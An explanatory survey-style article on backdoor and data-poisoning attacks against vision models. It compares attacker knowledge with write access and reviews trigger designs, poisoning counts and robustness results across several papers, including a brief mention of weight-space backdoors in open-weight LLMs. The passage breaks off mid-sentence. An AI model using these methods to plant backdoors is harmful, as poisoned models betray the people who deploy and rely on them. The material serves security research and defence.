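# Black-box and white-box assumptions in backdoor attacks on deployed vision models

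## What is a backdoor attack, and what do black-box and white-box mean for one?

A backdoor attack on a machine learning model plants hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model behaves as its owner expects. In computer vision, the trigger can be a printed sticker, a pair of glasses or a faint pattern laid over the whole picture, and the hidden behaviour is usually a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. For example, a face recognition system with a backdoor might admit any stranger who wears a particular style of sunglasses, while still recognising staff correctly.

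The name comes from ordinary software, where a backdoor is malicious code that lets an attacker in, for example with a secret password (Chen, Liu and colleagues, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, 2017). A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations, with no line of code that could hold such a password. The arrangement of these operations is the network's architecture, and the numbers they apply to the input are its weights, or parameters. During training, a program shows the network labelled images and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the errors. A backdoor therefore usually consists only of somewhat different weights, and someone who opens the file sees millions of numbers whether or not the network has a backdoor.

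Chen and colleagues imagine a company that has replaced its staff badges with face recognition. An intruder wants the system to identify him as an employee who may enter most rooms. That employee's identity is the target label, the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to inputs containing the trigger. The company's system is the victim model. Chen and colleagues call the trigger a "key", and many researchers call a backdoor a Trojan.

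The classic method is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds images to the training set that carry the trigger and, in the simplest version, the target label. Training strengthens whatever features predict the labels, and the trigger is the most reliable predictor in these images, so the network learns to respond to it alongside the ordinary features of faces or road signs. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a review of 183 backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) also list malicious code in the training program and direct changes to the weights as ways to insert a backdoor.

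### Measuring a backdoor

For example, an attacker might backdoor a classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes, with "dog" as the target label. The test set holds 1,000 images not used in training, 100 of which show dogs. Without the trigger, the model labels 940 images correctly, so its clean accuracy, the accuracy on ordinary inputs, is 94%. A tester then adds the trigger to the 900 images that don't show dogs, and the model labels 855 of them "dog". The attack success rate is 855 out of 900, or 95%.

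An attacker needs both numbers to be high. If clean accuracy falls noticeably, the owner has a reason to investigate, or to discard the model and train another. Many papers therefore also report this drop. If the same architecture, trained on clean data, gets 943 of the 1,000 images right, the backdoor has lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 percentage points.

The 100 dog pictures are left out of the success rate because the model should call them dogs anyway. Not all papers make this exclusion clear. Abad and colleagues define the rate as backdoor activations divided by triggered inputs, without specifying how to treat images that already belong to the target class. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, count triggered samples "misclassified" into the target class, which excludes the real dogs. If the tester instead puts the trigger on all 1,000 images and counts every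 answer of "dog", a model that still recognises the real dogs scores 955 out of 1,000, or 95.5%, half a point higher than with the dogs excluded. That difference hardly matters for a strong attack, but the choice of denominator matters a good deal for a weak one, because even a model with no backdoor would score close to 10% by recognising the dogs. The difference shrinks when there are many classes. Chen and colleagues worked with 1,283 people, so the target's own photographs made up less than a tenth of one percent of their test set.

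The reported success rate also depends on the rule for accepting an answer. Security systems often reject a match unless the model is confident, so Chen and colleagues counted a triggered image as a success only if the model gave the target label a probability above 0.85. They treated anything lower as "not sure". Counting the model's top answer regardless of confidence would give a higher rate for the same model. They also measured how often a wrong key worked, such as a different pair of glasses, and wanted that rate to be zero. If any pair of glasses triggered the backdoor, the company's own employees would set it off by accident, and someone would then look for the cause.

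A static trigger is the same on every image, while a dynamic trigger changes from one image to the next. Some backdoors respond to any triggered image, and others only to triggered images from a particular class, such as cats but not horses. A success rate over all 900 images would understate how well a class-specific backdoor works, because the attacker didn't intend it to work on most of them.

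The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered or added, so 500 poisoned images in a set of 50,000 is a rate of 1%. Rates allow comparisons between datasets of different sizes, but they don't show how many images the attacker has to poison. A rate of 0.01% means five images in a set of 50,000 and sixty in a set of 600,000. Chen and colleagues gave counts for this reason. Their larger attacks used around 50 images against a training set of about 600,000, and they argued that one compromised member of a data collection team could insert that many.

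Poisoning attacks also differ in how the poisoned images are labeled. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker gives them false labels, such as "dog" for a cat with the trigger. Anyone who looks at the picture and its label together can see the mismatch, even if the trigger itself is invisible. In clean-label poisoning, every image keeps its correct label. The attacker might add the trigger to pictures of dogs labeled "dog" and hope that the network learns to associate the trigger with that class. This is difficult because the network can classify those pictures by the dog, without relying much on the trigger. Feng and colleagues note that a clean-label trigger has to make the network's internal representation of an image collide with that of the target class, which usually takes more careful design.

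Dirty-label and clean-label attacks differ partly in the access they require. A dirty-label attacker must control both the images and their labels, while someone who posts photographs where a web scraper will find them may control only the images. Abad and colleagues regard clean-label attacks as the more realistic threat. They also found that researchers had tested the vast majority of the reviewed defences only against dirty-label attacks, so published results may give little indication of how well a defence works against an attacker who cannot change the labels.

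### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which also make a vision model give a wrong answer to a doctored image. With an adversarial example the attacker changes only the input. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of such attacks in computer vision, write the doctored image as x + δ, where x is the original and δ a small change. The attacker looks for the δ that moves the model's output F(x + δ) as far as possible from F(x), while keeping δ within a limit ε so that people do not notice:

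maximise D(F(x), F(x + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

D measures the difference between the two outputs. In one of their illustrations, a standard image classifier recognises a robin with 98.23% confidence, then mislabels the same photograph after each pixel's brightness is changed by at most 4 steps on a 255-step scale. The attack does not change the classifier, F, but exploits a weakness left by ordinary training.

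A backdoor attack changes the function that the victim model F computes by giving it weights θ′ instead of the weights θ that honest training would have produced. The attacker wants F with weights θ′ to return the correct label y for an ordinary image x, and the target label y′ for the same image with the trigger on it. The attacker picks the trigger first and then makes the model respond to it, whereas with an adversarial example the attacker fits a perturbation to an existing model.

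Glasses show how backdoor attacks differ from adversarial examples in practice. Before Chen and colleagues, other researchers had fooled face recognition with eyeglass frames, but those were adversarial examples, and each wearer needed frames made for that purpose. The glasses in the backdoor attack could be an ordinary pair from a shop, and any accomplice who knew which pair could wear them. However, the backdoor attack works only if someone has tampered with the model beforehand. Restoring a copy of the model from before the tampering removes the backdoor, but that copy is still vulnerable to adversarial examples.

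Some attacks combine backdoor and adversarial methods. Feng and colleagues optimise their trigger against a substitute model, which the attacker trains or downloads to stand in for the victim model. This resembles computing an adversarial perturbation, so the trigger might shift a model's answers somewhat even before any poisoning. One can check for this by testing the trigger on a model trained only on clean data, where any success is not due to a backdoor.

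### Knowledge and write access

Backdoor research took the terms white-box and black-box from work on attacks against models that were already trained. In the survey by Guo and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows the architecture and all the weights, and so can calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the model's error the most. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, perhaps the architecture without the weights, or data similar to the training data. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and the outputs they produce. That attacker can estimate the gradient from many queries, or build a substitute model, craft adversarial examples on it and rely on transfer, which means that those examples also work on the victim. All of these attackers can give the model an image, and they differ in what they know, so a single scale from white to black ranks the difficulty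 of their attacks fairly.

That single scale of knowledge doesn't work for backdoors, because knowing a model isn't enough to plant one. An attacker who has read every weight of a model on another company's server, but can't change anything there, is very well placed to craft adversarial examples but can't plant a backdoor. Someone who can add fifty pictures to the training set may well succeed without ever learning which architecture the victim used.

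A description of a backdoor attack must separate what the attacker knows from what they can change. The attacker may know the task, the training data, the architecture or the weights. Write access is the ability to change something the model depends on, which can be the training data, the training process, the weights, the model file or the hardware that runs it.

An attacker may know one part of a system without knowing another. He may know the architecture because the victim announced it, but know nothing about the data. Or he may have a good idea of the data because it came from public websites, but no idea of the architecture. Even an attacker who knows neither usually has to know something about the task. The intruder in the badge example must at least know that the system recognises faces and that the employee he wants to impersonate is enrolled in it, because otherwise he has no target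 label for his poisoned images.

The term "white-box" can also describe different amounts of information depending on when the attacker acts. An attacker who poisons a training set does so before the victim model's weights exist, so full knowledge can mean at most the architecture, the data and the training recipe. If the victim fine-tunes a published model, the attacker can also read the starting weights. An attacker who edits a finished model may have access to its final weights.

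Kinds of write access differ just as much. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) compares its attack with two earlier ones, BadNets and TrojanNN. BadNets, which dates from 2017 like the attack of Chen and colleagues, poisons the training data, so the model learns the backdoor when the victim trains it. TrojanNN doesn't need the original training data. Its attacker studies how particular neurons in the victim model respond, uses this to generate a small set of training images, and retrains the model. DeepPayload adds new operations to a compiled model, which a developer has already converted into the form a phone app runs, without poisoning data or retraining the victim model. A BadNets attacker therefore needs to be able to alter the dataset, a TrojanNN attacker needs a trainable copy of the model and a way to pass it on, and a DeepPayload attacker needs to be able to replace the model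 file.

*ArcGen* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors, assumes that the attacker has complete knowledge of the model and full control of its training. This is the most generous assumption about an attacker's access, and a natural one for a dishonest supplier who builds the model and delivers it finished.

An attacker who gains write access late in a model's life usually gains knowledge of the model too, because anyone who can overwrite a file of weights can normally read it. Hardware attacks can be an exception, since an attacker who can cause errors in a computer's memory may be able to flip bits in the stored weights without being able to read them there, and so has to learn from another source which bits to flip. Knowledge of a model does not, however, provide write access to it. Anyone may download and study a published model, but this doesn't let them change the copy that a hospital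 or carmaker is running.

Crossing the two questions gives these positions:

| The attacker can change | and knows little about the victim model | and knows part of it | and knows it fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (query access only) | Adversarial examples by trial and error | Adversarial examples carried over from a substitute model | Adversarial examples from exact gradients, but still no backdoor |
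| Training data | Chen and colleagues: add images without seeing the model or its data | Feng and colleagues, gray-box setting: know the task and data domain, approximate the model family | Feng and colleagues, white-box setting: know the architecture and data distribution; no weights exist yet |
| Training process | Malicious code in a shared training library, written before the victim chose a model | The same code, written for a known type of model | *ArcGen*: the attacker trains the model |
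| Weights | Rare, since overwriting usually implies reading | TrojanNN: reads and retrains the weights without the original data | A dishonest supplier edits its own model |
| Model file | Li and colleagues: add a component prepared in advance | The attacker adapts the component to the kind of model in the app | The attacker first analyses the whole file |
| Hardware | Random errors, which do damage but hardly produce a chosen behaviour | Errors aimed with the help of a similar model | Errors aimed with the help of an exact copy of the weights |

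The attacker knows more as you move right along a row. As you move down a column, the attacker acts from a different place, often in a different organisation, and faces different defences. For example, checking incoming images won't stop someone who replaces a file on a phone, and a signature on that file won't protect against images that were added to the training set a year earlier.

### How papers use the labels

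Published work rarely keeps the two questions apart, and the same label ends up on attackers who have little in common.

Chen and colleagues call their attack "black-box poisoning", meaning that the attacker does not know the model's architecture. They state separately that the attacker does not know the training data. The attacker can only add a few images to the training set. They contrast this with Trojan attacks, in which the attacker both knows and controls the model, so they were aware of the difference between knowledge and control, but they use "black-box" to describe only the attacker's knowledge.

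The subtitle of *DeepPayload* also uses "black-box", but for an attacker who has the victim's model file. The attacker decompiles the file into a diagram of its operations, inserts a new branch, reassembles the file and replaces the original with it. By the definitions in Guo and colleagues' survey, this would be a white-box attack because the attacker has the architecture and the weights. Li and colleagues call it black-box because the added component needs no prior knowledge of the model and no access to its training data, so one component can work for many models. The term here means that the method ignores the model's internals, even though the attacker has access to them.

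The two black-box attackers have almost nothing in common, because Chen and colleagues' attacker never touches the model while Li and colleagues' never touches the training data. A company that guarded against only one would have no protection from the other.

Abad and colleagues classify attacks by how much access and control the attacker has, from full to minimal. Their white-box attacker has the architecture, weights, training procedure and data, like someone who puts a backdoor into their own model and releases it to the public. Their black-box attacker can influence the model only indirectly. Their examples include a person who puts stickers on stop signs in the hope that somebody will photograph them for a training set, and a person who submits malicious inputs through a public interface. The second example shows that query access can become write access to the training data if the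 operator later trains on what users submit. Everything between white-box and black-box is gray-box, and their example is an attacker who can inject samples into part of the training data but controls neither the model nor its training.

That illustration fits Chen and colleagues' black-box attacker almost exactly. Li and colleagues' attacker, who has the model but not the data, would also count as gray-box under this scheme. Both of the "black-box" attacks above are therefore gray-box, for opposite reasons. Abad and colleagues say that their examples do not cover every configuration. Because the gray-box category holds whatever the other two leave out, it mixes different kinds of attack, and a defender learns very little from the label.

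*The Eminence in Shadow*, by Feng and colleagues, makes a cleaner comparison by varying only the attacker's knowledge. In every setting, the attacker can inject poisoned samples but has no control over the training procedure or the choice of model. In the white-box setting, the attacker's small private dataset comes from the same distribution as the victim's data, and the substitute model has the same architecture as the victim model. In the gray-box setting, the data still match but the architecture does not. In the black-box setting, the attacker has no direct knowledge of the task, the model or the data, and has to use public models and synthetic data. Because write access stays fixed, a difference in results between the settings can give some indication of how much knowledge helps the attacker, which a comparison between Chen and colleagues' attack and DeepPayload cannot.

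Even so, the labels need some care. Feng and colleagues describe the mismatch in their black-box experiments as one of architecture, so their results are firmer evidence about victims with an unfamiliar architecture than about victims whose task the attacker does not know. It is also awkward to assume that an attacker doesn't know the task in the dirty-label version, where the attacker has to put one of the victim's own labels on the poisoned images. Elsewhere, the paper gives more detail than a single label could, in a table that records separately whether each of ten attacks is independent of the victim's model and whether it works without the victim's data. One well-known clean-label attack is independent of the model but needs the data.

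Some definitions use "access" to mean both reading and changing. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) defines a black-box attacker as one with no direct access to any of the victim's assets, which it lists as the model, the running code and the datasets. A gray-box attacker has partial access, and the paper's examples are knowing the architecture, knowing the training settings or having part of the training data. Under this definition, a competitor who obtains a copy of some training images and a saboteur who can replace them are both gray-box attackers, though only the saboteur can plant a backdoor.

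The term "black-box" may describe the defender's access rather than the attacker's. In *ArcGen*, the defender can submit inputs and read the predicted probabilities but cannot inspect the model's internals, out of respect for the provider's intellectual property. The attacker in the same threat model knows and controls everything, so black-box backdoor detection does not imply a limited attacker.

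It is also not always clear which model the label refers to. *BackWeak* (2025) studies knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a new "student" model to imitate an existing "teacher". The attacker builds the teacher, plants a backdoor in it and publishes the weights. The attacker has white-box access to the teacher, with full control of its architecture, data and training, but does not know the architecture, distillation method or training settings of the student, which is the victim model, and does not have the victim's dataset. The one assumption in the attacker's favour is that the attacker's and victim's datasets, which share no images, come from a similar distribution. The attack could accurately be called either white-box or black-box, but either label alone would mislead a reader.

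Listing what the attacker can access and what they know avoids these problems. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) does this in its threat model: the attacker can read and write the full weight file and has a small reference dataset, but has no access to the victim's private training data and cannot observe the model while it runs. It also names people who could be in that position, such as a malicious maintainer or someone who has taken over a publishing account. The same kind of list works for vision models. In Chen and colleagues' attack, the attacker adds a few dozen labelled images to the training set and knows the task, but doesn't know the rest of the data or the architecture. In Li and colleagues' attack, the attacker can read the model file in an app and replaces it, but has none of the training data.

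## Can an attacker who knows nothing about the model plant a backdoor through its training data?

In experiments, researchers have planted backdoors in many vision models by altering a small part of the training set, with triggers they designed without using the victim model. It is harder to say how much access to the data this takes, because the attacker may still need hundreds of the right images.

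### Why one trigger works on many architectures

Suppose an attacker adds 57 photographs of different people to the training set of a face recognition system. Everyone in them wears the same purple sunglasses, and every photograph is labelled "Anna". During training, adjusting the weights to memorise one of these faces corrects one error, while adjusting them to respond to the sunglasses corrects all 57. Almost no other training images contradict the link between the sunglasses and the label, so the network learns to identify people wearing them as Anna. The attacker doesn't have to know which weights will change, because the victim's own training process makes the changes, whatever the architecture.

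Models learn the trigger less readily in clean-label poisoning, because Anna's face already predicts the label. The attacker then needs either to use a trigger that networks learn very easily or to poison a large share of Anna's photographs.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, examined backdoored networks to see how they had learned the trigger. In a network that reads handwritten digits, some first-layer filters, which detect small patterns, had become dedicated to the trigger, a few bright pixels in a corner. A traffic-sign network had no such filters, but three groups of neurons near its output became active only when the trigger was present. Both arrangements arose in training without anyone designing them. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone found a way to prevent adversarial examples, because neural networks are meant to pick out features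 and respond to them.

### The experiments of 2017

In their main test, Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They pasted a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, onto copies of stop signs and relabelled these as speed limits. The three resulting networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with a trigger as speed limits. Average accuracy on clean images was 90.0% without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% with one. But the network with the bomb trigger correctly classified only 76.3% of ordinary speed-limit signs, down from 88.3%. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence. Because this test used only one photograph, it shows that a physical trigger can work but not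 how often.

The attacker in BadNets is a dishonest company that trains the model on the victim's behalf, though many later papers treat the attack as the standard example of data poisoning. The victim sends the company the architecture, and the company may change the training settings or even set weights by hand. For some of the digit backdoors, Gu and colleagues had to change the training settings before the network would learn the poisoned data properly, which someone who could only supply data couldn't have done. Stamping and relabelling images requires no knowledge of the model, but these experiments don't show how well it works for an attacker who can't change the training.

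Chen and colleagues tested an outsider's attack by splitting about 600,000 video frames of faces into separate sets for training, making poisoned images and testing, so that the attacker never saw the victim's training images. Their smallest attack used a single photograph as the trigger. The attacker added five copies of it to the training data, each with slight random noise and labelled as someone else. In all ten repetitions, the network identified the photograph and 20 new noisy versions of it as that other person. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, against 97.83% without poisoning. However, the backdoor works only for that photograph and slight variations of it.

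A trigger that works on any face took more images. With purple sunglasses pasted digitally onto the poisoned faces, 57 images gave a success rate of around 90%. Blending a faint picture over the whole face took 115 images and succeeded 83% of the time with a cartoon and 97% with random noise. The attacker also had to make this pattern 2.5 to 10 times stronger at test time than in the training images.

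The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger. When Chen and colleagues made the glasses faint in the training images, 57 images were still enough for the purple sunglasses to exceed a 90% attack success rate, but a large pair of black-framed glasses reached only 7.25%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses work better because they cover more of the face. An attacker with no model to test on might discover such a failure only after the victim had deployed the system.

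The victim's model also affected how many poisoned images an attacker needed. Chen and colleagues repeated the attacks on VGG-Face, a network that others had already trained on clean faces, and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned data. Five images were still enough for the single-photograph backdoor. The cartoon pattern, which had reached 95.70% with 230 images on the first network, now needed 1,154 images to reach 92.70%. The random pattern became easier to plant, reaching 99.86% with 11 images, compared with 97.43% with 115 images before. The attacks worked without knowledge of the model, but an attacker would have struggled to predict whether a different model would require more images or fewer.

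The attack was harder with real glasses than with digital ones. Five friends of the researchers posed in a pair of sunglasses and a pair of reading glasses, from five angles each, giving 50 unedited photographs. To test one person, the researchers poisoned the training set with the 20 photographs of the other four in the same glasses and up to 180 digitally edited faces. With the sunglasses, the attack reached 100% success for two of the five people after 40 poisoned images, but stayed below 100% for the others even after 200. With the reading glasses, it reached at least 20% for everyone after 80 images. Each person's rate is based on only five photographs, so 20% means that one angle worked. One angle may be enough for an intruder who can turn his head in front of a camera. The figure of about 50 poisoned images that people usually quote from this paper comes from the digital attack.

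### Invisible triggers designed without a model

Anyone who inspects the training images can spot a trigger such as a pair of purple sunglasses. In *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues designed FTrojan to use a trigger that people would miss but a network would detect. FTrojan treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients (low frequencies) to fine grain (high frequencies). It strengthens one medium-frequency and one high-frequency pattern in the colour information, because the human eye is less sensitive to colour than to brightness. This adds the same faint texture to every image, so the attacker can compute it once, without a model.

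Wang and colleagues call their FTrojan attack black-box because the attacker has no access to the model, only to part of the training data. With 5% of the training set poisoned, it succeeded on between 99.25% and 99.97% of triggered images across five datasets of digits, traffic signs, objects and faces. The trigger combines two frequencies because fine patterns are the hardest to see but a smoothing filter can erase them, while coarser patterns survive filtering but become visible sooner.

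Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, derive their trigger from a formula, and they keep every label correct. At the design stage, their attacker knows only that the victim will classify natural photographs. They reason that a trigger should stand out from the ordinary variation between images. To measure this, they compare clean images with the same images after adding the trigger, and divide the shift in the average by the spread among the images, looking in whichever direction separates the two sets best. This leads to the objective

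maximise δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ, with every entry of δ between −1 and 1

Here δ is the trigger, a list of pixel changes that the attacker later scales down to make them faint. Σ is the covariance of natural images, which records how much each pixel varies and how strongly pixels vary together. Its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives the most weight to changes that natural images rarely contain.

Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar brightness. Suppose two such pixels each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. A trigger that brightens both, δ = (1, 1), scores about 1.05. A trigger that brightens one and darkens the other, δ = (1, −1), scores 20, although it changes each pixel by the same amount. The second trigger is statistically much more conspicuous because neighbouring pixels rarely vary in opposite directions.

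Estimating Σ would take a large collection of images, so Yang and colleagues assume that each pixel tends to resemble the four pixels above, below and beside it. They also allow only changes in brightness. Under these assumptions, the best pattern is a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide, because every pixel then differs as much as possible from its four neighbours.

The formula describes only images, so it can't establish that a network will learn the pattern. Yang and colleagues therefore compared eight patterns on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, using 20 poisoned images each time. With the checkerboard, the network gave the target label to 95.72% of images carrying the pattern, compared with 0.64% for random noise. Vertical stripes reached 84.01% and horizontal stripes 58.44%, although the theory rates the two equally. The researchers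 also solved the original objective using a Σ estimated from the full training set. The resulting trigger reached only 10.23% when colour changes were allowed, but 93.48% when it could change only brightness. The objective by itself is therefore a poor guide to what a network learns, and the trigger's success depends largely on the restriction to brightness. A network trained on clean data gave the target label to just 5.20% of images with the checkerboard, so the pattern's high success rate comes from the poisoning.

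Yang and colleagues ran the attack on four datasets, including CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs; CelebA-8, which sorts celebrity faces into eight classes by make-up and expression; and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of the training set | Share of the target class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
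| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% of 5,000 | 95.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% of 500 | 96.39% |
| CelebA-8 | 20 | 0.01% | 0.04% of 46,088 | 100% |
| ImageNet subset | 520 | 0.4% | 40% of 1,300 | 83.76% |

On CIFAR-10, a single poisoned image gave a success rate of 74.41%. On the ImageNet subset, which has larger and more varied photographs, the attacker has to alter 520 images, and success falls quickly with fewer, to 59.23% at 460 images. Those 520 images are only 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class, and someone who posts a few pictures online is unlikely to control that much of one class.

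In the experiments, the attacker also has the convenience of seeing the whole target class and replacing randomly chosen images in it with triggered versions. An outsider who can only add images would leave all 1,300 clean ones in place, and would probably need more poisoned images for the same effect.

The same poisoned images work better on some architectures than on others. With 20 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, success ranged from 89.09% to 98.83% on four convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. It was only 50.23% and 35.77% on two Transformers, which relate patches of the image to one another. With 100 poisoned images, success on the Transformers rose to 76.06% and 53.58%. Yang and colleagues suggest that Transformers learn poorly from only 50,000 small photographs, and these two also had the lowest clean accuracy. Their results with pretrained networks support this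 explanation. They fine-tuned three networks already trained on the full ImageNet, one of them a Transformer, on the poisoned subset, and success was between 79.21% and 84.51% for all three.

### Why published poisoning rates disagree

Feng and colleagues list the lowest poisoning rate at which each of ten attacks exceeds 90% success. They give 7% for both BadNets and the blended attack of Chen and colleagues. Yet Chen and colleagues reported success with around 50 images in 600,000, or roughly 0.008%, more than 800 times lower.

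Part of the gap comes from attributing the glasses attack's 0.008% to the blended attack. The blended attack needed at least 115 images, about 0.02% of the training set, and a stronger pattern at test time. With the correct figure, the gap is still a factor of more than 300.

Class size can account for much of the rest. The face dataset has 1,283 people with an average of about 470 photographs each, so 115 poisoned images come to one for every four genuine photographs of an average target. Feng and colleagues use CIFAR-10 by default, where a poisoning rate of 7% means 3,500 images, or seven for every ten genuine images in the target class. Relative to the target class, the two figures differ by a factor of about three. The poisoning rates differ far more because most images in the face dataset are of people other than the target.

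This is only arithmetic, and class size can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues found that FTrojan achieved a high success rate on CIFAR-10 with only 0.1% of the training images poisoned, or 50 images, but needed up to 1% on German traffic signs. CIFAR-10 has the same number of classes for both FTrojan and the blended attack, so the difference between them on that dataset must come from the trigger, its strength or how the researchers trained the victim model.

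The 7% is not a firm minimum either. Wang and colleagues ran BadNets with a small white square as the trigger, and it reached 94.80% on CIFAR-10, apparently at their default 5% rate. On the traffic signs it reached only 84.98%. Feng and colleagues' table does not give the dataset or trigger strength behind each minimum. Their text gives a range of 0.5% to 7% for a group of attacks that includes WaNet, which the table puts at 10%. They also describe competing methods as typically needing 1% or more, although six of the nine earlier attacks in the table need less.

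Results for Narcissus, a clean-label attack that optimises its trigger on a substitute model, vary even more. Feng and colleagues list its minimum poisoning rate as 0.05% and report 39.1% success in a comparison where their default rate was 0.01%. Yang and colleagues measured only 0.53% success on CIFAR-10 at a rate of 0.04%, four times that default. They applied the same tight limit on pixel changes to nearly all the attacks they compared. This may explain much of the difference, since an attack tuned for a more visible trigger can fail completely under such a limit.

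Chen and colleagues counted only confident answers as successes, which if anything raises the number of images an attack needs, so differences in how researchers measure success don't explain their low figure. The minimum poisoning rate depends on the trigger, dataset, victim model and success rule, so applying a rate from one system to another is risky. The number of poisoned images and their share of the target class better indicate the access an attacker must obtain.

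### What the attacker still has to know

None of these attackers knows the architecture, but all of them know the task, at least in broad terms (for example, "classifying natural photographs"), and have a target label from the victim's label set. An attacker would also have to know roughly how many images the target class contains to judge how many poisoned images are needed.

The attacker must also guess how the victim prepares images before the network receives them. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the attacker had not seen the training images, but the poisoned faces came from the same collection as the victim's and had been aligned in the same way. If a real attacker guessed the cropping or alignment wrong, the glasses might end up in a different place or at a different size.

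Fine patterns are especially sensitive to resizing. If an attacker draws one-pixel squares on a large photograph and the victim then shrinks it, the light and dark squares average out to grey. Yang and colleagues tested blurring, a related case. Weak blur made little difference, but strong blur cut the checkerboard's success rate to nearly zero on CIFAR-10 and to between 9.68% and 12.53% on the ImageNet subset. Larger squares and more poisoned images raised it to between 51% and 71% on CIFAR-10 and to around 55% on the subset, where the attacker had to alter half of the target class. An attacker can therefore prepare for blurring by using larger squares and poisoning more images, but only if he expects it.

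The attacker benefits from knowing whether the victim trains a network from scratch or starts from an existing one, as the results with VGG-Face and the Transformers indicate. The attacker also needs access to the data, such as through a job on the team that collects it.

### Augmentation and distillation

Developers often augment training images by flipping, cropping, rotating or slightly distorting them to add variety. Augmentation may spoil a trigger that depends on exact pixels. Yang and colleagues used it when they trained their victim models, so the checkerboard's success rates already reflect some of its effect.

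*INK* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2023) uses the variance of an image's brightness, which is roughly its contrast, as a trigger that such changes barely affect. In one version, the attacker changes only labels, as a dishonest annotator could, and gives the target label to the training images with the highest variance. The network learns to associate high contrast with the target, and the attacker later triggers the backdoor by raising the contrast of any image. In the other version, the attacker changes only images, as a dishonest image provider could, and uses a substitute model to make the target-class images harder to recognise by their content.

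Liu and colleagues tested both versions under noise and four geometric or filtering changes. The label version kept a success rate of at least 96.8% on CIFAR-10 and 86.9% on German traffic signs. The image version kept at least 93.7% and 75.8% respectively. WaNet, which warps the image slightly, fell to between 39.5% and 62.4% on CIFAR-10, and noise reduced it to 3% on the traffic signs. LIRA, which optimises its trigger during training, stayed above 96% on CIFAR-10 under the other changes but dropped to 13.5% under noise, so an attack that is robust to one kind of augmentation can still be very fragile under another.

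Distillation is a harder test for a backdoor to survive. A cautious owner can train a teacher network on a large untrusted dataset, then train a student to imitate it on a smaller trusted one. Because the trusted images don't contain the trigger, the teacher behaves normally on them and the student cannot learn the backdoor. Four earlier attacks, including WaNet and Narcissus, had success rates of 78.6% to 99.1% in the teacher, but none exceeded 3.5% in the student. Liu and colleagues did not include the stickers of BadNets or the glasses of Chen and colleagues in this comparison. The same reasoning suggests that a backdoor triggered by an artificial sticker would not reach the student, while one triggered by a common pair of glasses might if enough people in the trusted photographs wore them.

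Some trusted photographs have high contrast. The backdoored teacher gives those images the target label, and the student learns to associate high contrast with that label. After distillation, the label version of INK succeeded in 85.3% to 100% of cases and the image version in 94.3% to 98.8%, even when the student's architecture differed from the teacher's.

A backdoor can also partly survive fine-tuning on clean data. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs, it recognised 74.9% of ordinary signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A network without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger still lowered accuracy, but it did not produce a chosen label. The 25% drop in accuracy in their abstract comes from a version in which the attacker also amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger, which requires write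 access to the weights.

INK's backdoor is persistent, but because its trigger occurs naturally, some ordinary high-contrast images will activate it without any attacker. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this kind of accidental activation when they tested wrong pairs of glasses. INK also requires more access to the data than its 1% poisoning rate suggests. In the label version, the attacker ranks all the training images by variance to decide which count as high-contrast. In the image version, he also reduces the contrast of high-contrast images from other classes, so he must be able to edit images throughout the dataset, not only those in the target class.

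## What does a substitute model add to a poisoning attack, and how well do its results transfer?

A substitute model lets an attacker estimate how the victim's training will respond to poisoned images. The estimate is most useful in clean-label poisoning, which needs many more images than dirty-label poisoning for the same effect. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) pasted a small white square onto 100 CIFAR-10 training images, labelled them all as the target class, and achieved an attack success rate of 87.8%. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) put a small patterned patch on 250 aeroplane images from the same dataset, kept the correct labels, and achieved 30.81%. Both groups trained ResNet18, a common convolutional network, but used different patches and training settings, so the comparison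 is rough.

The gap comes from how training corrects errors. With cross-entropy, the usual loss function, an image pushes up the score of its labelled class in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that class. If the network gives a picture of an airliner a 99% probability of being an aeroplane, the push is 0.01, which barely strengthens the response to a trigger in the corner of the picture. If an attacker labels a cat as an aeroplane and the network gives that label a probability of 1%, the push is 0.99, and much of it strengthens the response to the trigger because the cat looks nothing like an aeroplane. A clean-label attacker therefore wants pictures of real aeroplanes that the network has trouble classifying, or a trigger that it learns unusually easily.

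The attacker can't look up p on the victim model, because the victim has yet to train it. Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, write the attacker's problem as one optimisation inside another:

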